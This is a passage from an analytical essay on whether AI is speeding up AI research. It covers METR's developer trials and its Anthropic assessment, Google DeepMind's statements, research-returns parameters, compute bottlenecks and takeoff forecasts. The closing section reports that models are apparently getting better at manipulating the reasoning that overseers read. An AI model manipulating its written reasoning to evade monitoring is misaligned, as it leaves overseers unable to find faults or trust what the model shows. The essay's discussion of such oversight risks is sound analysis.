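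AI can also create work, which reduces the gain. If people need ten extra days to check the code in the example above, the cycle takes 83 days and runs only 1.2 times as fast.

Checking ideas may become the bottleneck in other sciences too. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, asks how science will validate the large number of ideas it expects AI to produce. In AI research, checking an idea often requires paying for a training run.

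### METR's trials with programmers

The best-known experiment on whether AI helps people finish tasks sooner found that it slowed them down. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers for METR and had them complete 246 tasks on mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmers could use AI. Those who could mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

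Beforehand, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%, but it had made them take 19% longer. As a measure of AI, this result is now mainly of historical interest, because the tools date from early 2025 and the programmers knew their projects so well that they needed less help. But it still shows how wrong people can be about their own speed.

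METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025, in which ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR published the results on 24 February 2026, four days after Altman's interview in New Delhi.

| Programmers | When | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | February to June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
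| 10 of the same people | From August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

An 18% cut in time means working about 1.2 times as fast. Both of the newer intervals include no change, so the data alone do not prove that AI helped. METR still thought programmers were probably gaining more from AI than a year earlier, partly because of what they said in interviews. It also thought its estimates were probably too low.

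METR thought so because it no longer had a reliable control group. The study requires people to do about half their tasks without AI, and a growing number refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more people to refuse. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One programmer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

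Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of the time AI saves. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would cut the time needed by 5% on seven of them and by 80% on the other three. Over all ten, it would save 27.5%. If the programmer submits only the first seven, the measured saving will be 5%.

Some programmers also worked on something else while an agent was busy, and found it hard to say how long the agent's task had taken them. METR has considered assigning each person to work either with AI or without it for the whole study. That would stop people from picking tasks, but would make it even harder to find programmers, since some would have to give up AI altogether.

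*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the same data, looked for larger gains among particular tasks and people. It estimated a speed-up of 6% over the whole sample, 12% on tasks that programmers had predicted AI would shorten substantially, and 25% for the person who seemed to benefit most. The programmers therefore had some idea of where AI would help, and including the tasks they didn't submit would probably raise the average. But none of the estimates for the tasks they did submit is close to the doubling or tripling that people often report.

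Testing the models without people involved has also become harder. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in November that public models were quickly getting better at skills useful for AI research, and that these skills were getting harder to measure.

### What people report, and how much code they write

In a survey by METR (2026), the median technical worker said that AI had made them three times as fast. Respondents said it had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked. Both answers can be right, because if AI cuts a two-day job to two hours, people will start doing jobs that weren't worth two days.

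The respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later, and they expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. But in March 2025, AI was slowing down the programmers in METR's first trial. That is a reason to discount the survey, though both results could be right because the two groups did different work. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they remembered the trial.

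Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report to help argue that its models could not yet automate research. METR thought the results provided little evidence either way, since the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people are known to answer such questions badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. From this, METR researcher Kwa (2026) argued that if a line of code is still worth as much, coding agents alone must have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

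The argument is better than it first looks. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, they could do only twice as much of the other work, so they could use only twice as much code. People who find it worthwhile to write eight times as much must be using code in place of some of the other work. That makes faster coding more valuable to them than it would be if the proportions were fixed.

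Its weakness is the assumption about how much a line of code is worth. Agents may write longer programs than people do. In a discussion of Kwa's post on LessWrong, one reader said they could test more product ideas, faster and more cheaply, but found good ones about as often as before. At a company in that position, code output could rise eightfold while progress hardly changed.

### Anthropic's doubled pace

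METR got much closer to measuring a lab's overall progress in the autumn of 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

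The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this drop could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to tests than its rivals' are.

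Adding the newest unreleased models also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that the public models alone could fit an explanation in which Anthropic made one jump with a model called Mythos and otherwise improved at the usual rate, but the unreleased models don't fit it.

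More chips or more staff could also make the index rise faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of it. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, the pace without AI's extra help would have been 1.2, so the research speed-up is 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. Anthropic's staff already had some help from AI in 2024 and 2025, the baseline for this figure, so the speed-up compared with having no AI should be somewhat larger.

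By the bottleneck formula, AI can speed up research by a factor of 1.7 only if it accelerates work that used to take up at least 41% of the research cycle. Faster coding alone would not be enough if coding were only 30% of the work. So if METR's estimate is about right, either coding took up more than 30% of Anthropic's research, or AI was also helping with other work, such as analysing results.

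The estimate is weaker evidence of how quickly AI is getting better at messy work. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Scripps News, described the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before, but METR's claim covers only well-specified tasks, those with a clear right answer. Labs can train models on such tasks more easily than on running a project or judging a research proposal, so progress there may have sped up more than elsewhere.

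Anthropic's estimates were similar, but its public wording was more cautious. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the company said in the public version of its August risk report that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Nobody can measure a research speed-up to within 2%, so readers of the public version probably thought the speed-up was further below two than Anthropic had reason to believe.

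The difference also matters for safety because Anthropic has a threshold meant to give early warning of risks from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

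Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. Mowshowitz infers that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. He may be right, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

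METR's expectations count in favour of its finding, because people who expect a small effect are less likely to convince themselves that they have found a large one. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

METR also thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, shortly before Altman spoke in New Delhi in February 2026. If OpenAI's experience was like Anthropic's, AI doing AI research accounted for less of the progress he had recently seen than of the progress later in the year. The Decoder's version of his remarks, in which internal AI was already bringing AGI close, is therefore somewhat harder to support for February than it would be for November.

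OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, tracks how much the company's staff use agents, what the agents cost compared with human labour and how researchers spend their time. It also counts lines of code and experiments, and follows OpenAI's score on a capability index. The index is the closest of these to a measure of research progress. Agents make experiments easy to launch, so a lab can run twice as many and learn little more if most of the extra ones were not worth running.

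### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google released a safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), with its model of the same name in October. The report found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but it also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved.

On 29 November the Financial Times published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that he credited it with the faster release schedule. Google had launched four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November.

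The two accounts agree about autonomy. Kavukcuoglu seems to have used "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI that helps researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs. This is close to what the October report described as automating some components. He did not claim that the process runs by itself, and he said that people would continue to oversee it.

Google's October finding and Kavukcuoglu's November remark are harder to reconcile on speed, but both could be true, because AI can contribute a lot even when the pace of progress is steady. Suppose improvements are getting harder to find, and without AI the lab's progress would have slowed to 70% of its earlier rate. If AI brought it back to 100%, it would be speeding up research by a factor of about 1.4, but the lab would be progressing no faster than before. AI's contribution may also have grown between the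 finding and the remark, although a few weeks is not much time.

The run of launches adds little support for Kavukcuoglu's claim. The four models offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, and a lab can prepare several such versions together and release them one after another.

Both accounts came from interested parties. Announcing rapid self-improvement in a safety report would have led people to ask for stricter safeguards, while announcing it in a newspaper interview is good publicity. The October report still deserves more weight because it made a specific claim about the whole research process, whereas "a major factor" could describe almost any sizeable contribution.

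### Research without people

By early December 2026, no lab had reported that AI was doing its research without people. OpenAI's "research intern" works under human direction. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) gives an early answer of "No", based on InnovationEval, an evaluation by the research group Epoch AI.

Some people expect this to change soon. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude would be leading research there by mid-2027 and might be close to automating all of it by the end of that year, a few months before OpenAI's target of March 2028.

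If AI does automated tasks ten times as fast as people, the bottleneck formula implies that automating the last fifth of the work would add more speed than automating the first four fifths. Research would run 3.6 times as fast with 80% of the work automated, 5.3 times as fast with 90%, and ten times as fast with all of it. The last fifth may also be the hardest part to automate, because it probably includes deciding which expensive experiments are worth running.

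## Whether faster research leads to a faster takeoff

A lab that does research twice as fast will not necessarily get from AGI to superintelligence in half the time. Ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so a lab needs more effort each year to keep the same pace. But AI research is unusual in that a lab can use a better model to do more research, which may lead to a still better model.

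Altman never explained in his published remarks how faster research would produce a faster takeoff. If his forecast does rest on AI speeding up research, it needs an argument like this one:

1. AI will do most AI research.
2. Better AI will add to the total research effort.
3. The added effort will yield enough progress to offset ideas becoming harder to find.
4. A shortage of compute will not stop this.
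5. The AI that results will be superintelligent.

If all five premises are true, they lead to a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms alone make AI progress accelerate while the stock of chips stays fixed. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give all five together about a 33% chance. But Altman predicted a faster takeoff, not an explosion, and a lab that keeps buying chips could have a faster takeoff without an explosion. So someone can reject a premise and still expect a faster takeoff.

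AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned in September 2026 that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion, as Stan reported in *The window for action may close* (2026).

### More copies or more abilities

The claim that AI will do most AI research is still a forecast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) extended a graph Anthropic had shared of how far it had automated its research tasks, and the trend reached full automation in late 2027. This assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than the earlier ones, which is doubtful.

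If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But if the system cannot judge experiments, running more copies will not fix that. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accounts for this limit by modeling research as a range of tasks that cannot easily replace one another. In the model, better technology gets more research out of each chip and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. A 1% improvement in technology shrinks that share by μ%, where μ is a parameter of the model.

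Suppose 20% of the work is work only people can do. By the bottleneck formula, AI can then speed up research at most fivefold, however many copies a lab runs. Ten doublings of the technology would shrink the human share to about 0.6% if μ is 0.5, raising the maximum speedup to 160-fold, but only to 10% if μ is 0.1, raising the maximum to tenfold. These values are invented, but they illustrate why the number of copies is a poor guide to how much research AI can do.

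### When progress feeds on itself

Forecasters use a number called r to judge whether extra research effort can outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If AI does all the research and the supply of chips is fixed, each doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

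The economists Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this equation for how quickly algorithms improve:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, F is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how earlier progress affects the next improvement, and λ describes how much effort researchers waste by duplicating each other's work. Then r = λ ÷ (1 − φ).

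In the simplest case, φ is zero, so the same effort always adds the same absolute amount to A. Going from 2 to 4 then takes twice as much progress as going from 1 to 2. Doubling the effort makes progress 2^r times as fast, so each doubling of A takes 2 ÷ 2^r, or 2^(1−r), times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of the tenth doubling | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Twenty doublings (about a million-fold) |
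|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.7 months | 35 months | 43 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 60 months | 120 months |
| 0.8 | 21 months | 121 months | 605 months |

Ten doublings take three years at r = 1.2 and ten years at r = 0.8. Twenty doublings take less than four years at r = 1.2, with the second ten taking less than nine months, but fifty years at r = 0.8. The distance from AGI to superintelligence therefore has little effect on the length of the takeoff if r is comfortably above 1, and a large effect if r is below 1.

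The threshold at r = 1 is more certain than the dates. Whitfill and Wu cap λ at 1 because adding researchers should not make each of them more productive. With that cap, r can exceed 1 only if φ is above zero. If λ is 1, the ten doublings take about 38 months at r = 1.2 and 148 months at r = 0.8.

An r of 0.8 sounds like bad news for a fast takeoff, but the table assumes that nobody buys another chip. If chips keep multiplying, they add AI researchers even when software alone cannot sustain the acceleration. In the same model, the pace of software progress then approaches

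software doublings per year = r × chip doublings per year ÷ (1 − r)

If r = 0.8 and a lab doubles its chips every year, the pace of software progress would approach four doublings a year. If progress started at the same pace as in the table, the first ten doublings would take about three and a half years instead of ten, almost as fast as at r = 1.2 without new chips. For someone who doubts the software explosion, this is the best reason to expect a faster takeoff. But AI would still have to do all the research, and progress would slow down if the lab ran out of money or electricity for new chips.

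At the other extreme, a constant r of 1.2 would produce infinitely many doublings within four years, which is impossible because software must eventually reach a limit. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden of the research organisation Forethought, puts that limit at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the starting efficiency, or about 20 to 53 doublings. An explosion could therefore produce very large gains before it died out.

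### What researchers have estimated

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* treats r as crucial to the pace of AI development. Epoch estimated r at about 1.4 for image-recognition software, meaning that training efficiency doubled 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. Forethought's central estimate for AI research is about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If we spread the probability evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, the chance that r exceeds 1 is about 58%.

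Estimates vary so much partly because labs have been adding people and chips at the same time. A common method, described in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of all research inputs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. Suppose research labour grows 1.6-fold a year and research chips fourfold.

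If labour produced all the progress, r would be about 3.8, far above the threshold. If labour and chips contributed equally, r would be about 1.9, but only half of the research input could grow once the chips were fixed, so the returns to labour alone would be 0.97, just below the threshold. The growth figures for labour and chips are assumptions, but the same record of progress can support either an explosion or a fizzle, depending on how much of it came from labour and how much from chips.

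Another possible error comes from algorithms that work better at larger scales. Davidson's example is mixture of experts, a design in which only part of a model works on each piece of text. Suppose it makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. A lab that discovers it while training small models and then expands its training runs a thousandfold may credit the algorithm with a fourfold gain. During a software explosion, training runs would stay about the same size, so most of that gain would not appear.

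How much this inflates r depends on what labs measure. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 to match it. The new algorithms look about 3.3 times as efficient, but only 2.5 times as efficient if the company tests them at the size of its 2025 model. Davidson thinks the bias is small in practice because labs probably check their algorithms every few months, before training runs have grown much. This is a reasonable guess about what companies do internally, and he asks them to publish the figures because it is a guess.

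Better data also counts as software progress in these estimates. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of the training recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while improvements in the models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, well below the estimate by Ho and colleagues. But the largest runs used only 10^19 operations, and the experiment covered only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

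AI researchers can filter old text and write new exercises, but they cannot produce another body of human writing as large as the internet. If much of the past gain came from larger or better collections of human writing, the same amount of research may yield less in future. If it came mostly from better filtering, AI could continue that work. Patel and Han's headline figures do not separate the gains from these two sources.

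### When the chips stay the same

Compute is the hardest problem for the argument, because a lab with millions of AI researchers but no more chips than before may not be able to test most of their ideas. It also needs chips to run the researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats experiments, running AI systems and training new models as separate places where a shortage could slow progress. A lab can't use the same chips for all three at once.

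Whitfill and Wu tried to measure whether labour can replace compute in AI research. They compiled figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and used changes in the labs' mix of compute and staff as compute became cheaper relative to wages to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution. Labour can largely replace compute if σ is above 1, but each is of limited use without the other if σ is below 1.

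The baseline estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, was 2.58. Labs bought far more compute per employee as compute became cheaper relative to labour, as one would expect if the two could replace each other.

But the largest models were also growing, so an experiment close to their size became more expensive even though each operation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments produces no extra progress.

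The table shows how much research effort a lab would have under different values of σ if AI multiplied its labour and its compute stayed the same. It gives labour and compute equal weight.

| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (baseline estimate) | 4.6 times the effort | 35 times | No ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No ceiling |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
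| 0 (close to the other estimate) | No change | No change | No change |

If σ is below 1, effort reaches a ceiling, and a software explosion can happen only if φ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find a φ above 1 fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI. If σ is above 1, the condition is that r exceeds 1. If σ is exactly 1, the threshold for r is higher, because only labour's share of the effort grows. If labour supplies half, r has to exceed 2.

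Neither estimate is strong evidence. Each rests on 27 observations, one for each lab in each year. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute the labs used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they admit that their second estimate could be badly wrong because of it. The baseline estimate uses better data but ignores the growth of the models. Accounting for that growth should have made no difference if the baseline were right, but it changed the answer completely.

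A lab might also get past the ceiling by learning more from small experiments. If runs a thousandth of the size of a frontier model's reliably predicted results at full size, a lab could test a thousand ideas with the compute needed for one full-sized run. Whitfill and Wu hold this ability constant, but an AI that understood training better than people do might improve it. Algorithms like mixture of experts, Davidson's example, would limit the gain, because a lab could easily mistakenly discard a method that gives a fourfold improvement at full size but only a 1.1-fold improvement in a small run.

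*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute about two thirds of the weight among research inputs, which cuts the returns to labour roughly threefold, to below 1. The post proposes that labs settle the matter by giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets. This would be far more informative than another regression on guessed headcounts. If teams with half the chips made nearly as much progress, the shortage of compute would be a weak objection to a faster takeoff.

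### Algorithms have done most of the work, with a lot of chips

Evidence from inside Anthropic supports both sides. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and he says public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. But he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

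The two statements are compatible because they are about different uses of chips. A lab can train a much better model without a much larger training run, but it may have needed an enormous number of experiments to find out how. So Kaplan's figures are good evidence that a shortage of compute for training would not stop a takeoff, but they don't weaken the objection that a shortage of compute for experiments would.

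Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must have become for the company's overall progress to double, as METR estimated it had. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so algorithms would have to improve about two to three times as fast. Improving them takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. The lab also uses up easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

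These numbers are very uncertain, as Cotra says, and the staff's estimate is a weak check on them because people judge their own speed badly. If the numbers are roughly right, a lab has to make its researchers ten times as fast to double its pace, in large part because the supply of experiments is fixed. Cotra still thinks the acceleration could compound quickly, and says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation works only if the gain in labour keeps growing, because a constant tenfold gain would not sustain the faster pace.

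Anthropic has also been adding research chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers have become faster has a strong incentive to give them more compute. Tadepalli's adjustment for this lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's guess of about 80% to less than half. Anthropic would then have sped up at least 1.5-fold without AI's extra help, instead of 1.2-fold, and AI would have contributed a factor of at most about 1.3, instead of 1.7.

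AI may still have contributed indirectly, because faster researchers made the extra chips worth buying. But a software explosion involves no extra chips. One version of Tadepalli's calculation gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. Whitfill and Wu's condition would then require r to exceed 1.8 for progress to accelerate on fixed chips, which is well above Forethought's central estimate. Tadepalli says the result about Anthropic does not depend on those exact weights.

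The compute premise is therefore the weakest of the five if it means that progress will accelerate without new hardware. It is much more plausible when applied to a company like OpenAI, which is buying chips as fast as it can, and nothing Altman said in New Delhi depends on progress accelerating without new hardware.

### Whether better software becomes superintelligence

Even a thousandfold gain in software efficiency could leave AI short of superintelligence. A lab could use the gain to run a thousand times as many copies of the same model, or to train one that is better at mathematics but still makes mistakes counting objects. The argument that faster research leads to a faster takeoff depends on progress in AI research spreading to nearly all intellectual work.

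Measures of software progress do not closely track models' abilities. The usual measure for pretraining is loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a collection of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, the month Altman spoke, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

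That timing is the best public sign that something had changed at OpenAI by the time Altman talked of a faster takeoff. The data go by release dates, and he would have known about the models before they came out. But we can't tell from a falling loss whether AI researchers, human researchers or larger training runs brought it down. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), METR puts the acceleration anywhere from fourfold to tenfold, and the models' measured capabilities have not accelerated to match.

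Abilities can also improve while loss stays the same. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. Kaplan attributes gains like these to reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3, but GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149. These comparisons are rough because the evaluators did not use the same settings for every model.

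Reinforcement learning makes the last premise more plausible for work that a computer can check and less plausible for other work. An AI that improves its own training can give its successor a million more programming exercises, but it would find it harder to produce that many reliable judgments of whether a business strategy was wise.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects this obstacle to disappear. In the debate Patel hosted in November 2026, he argued that once progress accelerated, current AI's need for huge amounts of data would "melt away relatively quickly", leaving systems that learn flexibly from all kinds of experience. Such systems are clearly possible, since people learn to judge a strategy from far fewer examples than today's AI needs, but AI researchers may not find out how to build them soon. Kokotajlo also assumes that progress will accelerate, so his argument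 is not evidence that it will.

Ege Erdil, his opponent, doubts that software alone will speed up progress much. He described the idea as a feedback loop, running on a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed stock of real data, that would have to continue for many orders of magnitude and might compress ten years of progress into six months. He thinks there is too little evidence to consider this likely, and gives it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

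Erdil knows the numbers well, having co-written a 2024 analysis of the returns to research. Whitfill and Wu summarise it as finding that an explosion was possible but that the evidence was mixed. His caution is the stronger position in this part of the debate, because every estimate of r is consistent with values above and below 1, and a probability above 50% also needs the other premises to hold. Still, a 10% to 20% chance within three years is high for an event of that size.

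### Slow offices and fast labs

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different case for a slow transition, arguing that companies and institutions take decades to absorb a general-purpose technology. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners had redesigned buildings and working methods around it. On this view, hospitals and courts will adopt AI slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

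Most of this concerns AI's economic effects, not its capabilities. The labs adopt AI tools unusually quickly because their staff build them and need nobody else's permission to try them. OpenAI's researchers can use a new agent without waiting for hospitals to adopt it. Someone could therefore accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about diffusion and still expect superintelligence in 2028.

However, adoption can affect capability in two ways. First, some skills require experience that a lab cannot simulate. Makers of driverless cars learn from unusual situations on real roads, so they get less data if a city keeps the cars out. Second, adoption brings in revenue. Labs buy chips with money from customers and investors, and investors will not wait forever for customers to adopt AI. If software alone cannot sustain an explosion, slow adoption could therefore lengthen the takeoff by reducing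 the supply of new chips. Slow adoption would hardly matter if r were well above 1 and compute were no obstacle.

### From monthly models to an explosion

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has built the most detailed public model of this process. The model tracks effective compute, which combines chips with software efficiency, and estimates how much is needed for each stage of automation. The original version used the length of the programming tasks AI could complete to estimate when it would take over coding. As *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their preferred method in August to one based on how much AI speeds up programmers. They subtract 1 from the speedup multiplier, estimate how quickly the result doubles, and extend the trend until a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI.

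METR's assessment of Anthropic three months later surprised the group. They estimated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, so they kept only the model runs that matched the new estimate.

In those runs, the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" was February 2027. At that stage, a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the best human team in the world without AI. When the group also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the median moved later, because the remaining runs were growing more slowly. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

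All the forecasters in the group now think such a system will probably arrive in 2027 unless the labs deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will follow before 2028. They also used a simple model of Davidson's, in which superintelligence is about a year away, but only if a software explosion happens.

Their revision was in the right direction, though probably too large. The actual outcome was in the least likely 4% of their model's results, so the model may be wrong in ways that choosing among its runs will not fix, and the group had not settled on an explanation for the error. The new dates also depend heavily on the 1.7 figure. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of only 1.3, and Tadepalli's correction would reduce AI's part in the acceleration to about the same number. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly,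 There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He adds that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can move the predicted dates a great deal.

Dean Ball, the policy analyst who had been struck by Altman's words at the summit, says self-improvement might bring anything from noticeably better models every month or two to an intelligence explosion. The lower end of that range does not require r to exceed 1, or more thinking to make up for a lack of chips. A lab could reach it with AI doing most of the routine research, people choosing the experiments, and a growing supply of compute. Two or three years of such releases might be enough to make Altman right about a faster takeoff, though a decade of them would still be a long takeoff by the standards of his 2026 forecasts.

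## Why the speed of takeoff matters for preparation

A two-year takeoff would give governments, companies and safety researchers a fifth of the time they would have in a ten-year one. In April 2026, when OpenAI published policy proposals for superintelligence, Altman explained why this worries him. According to the transcript in OpenAI's *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (2026), he said the public and its leaders are likely to make better decisions the longer they can debate an idea before they have to decide.

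At the same event a speaker, apparently Altman, recalled a night in early 2020 when he expected a lockdown and walked through San Francisco in a mask, past people breathing in each other's faces in bars. He said he felt the same way now because the models had already reached a new level "but society has not digested them yet". The comparison probably understates the problem, because doctors in 2020 knew roughly what to prepare for from earlier epidemics, while nobody has any experience with a superintelligence.

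By December Altman was saying that even people in the industry could not see far ahead. 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese write-up of his interview with the investment firm a16z, reports that he thought people in 2000 could predict 2020 fairly accurately and people in 2020 could roughly make out 2025, but he could not judge 2029 with any confidence. He overstates how predictable 2020 was, since few forecasters in 2000 expected smartphones. Still, if he is right about 2029, legislators now have to write rules for systems that nobody can describe.

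### Finding faults before the next model

In a slow takeoff, people can find a fault in one generation of models, work out its cause and correct it before they train the next. If this takes six months and a new generation arrives every year, the correction is ready in time. But if a new generation arrives every month, labs will have trained about five more with the same fault by then, and some of those models may already be helping to train their successors.

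The checks may also be getting slower, just as faster progress leaves less time for them. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI 'An Alien Mind'* (2026) reports that Pachocki, the chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that this method was becoming less reliable, partly because models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. If so, researchers need more time to find a fault.

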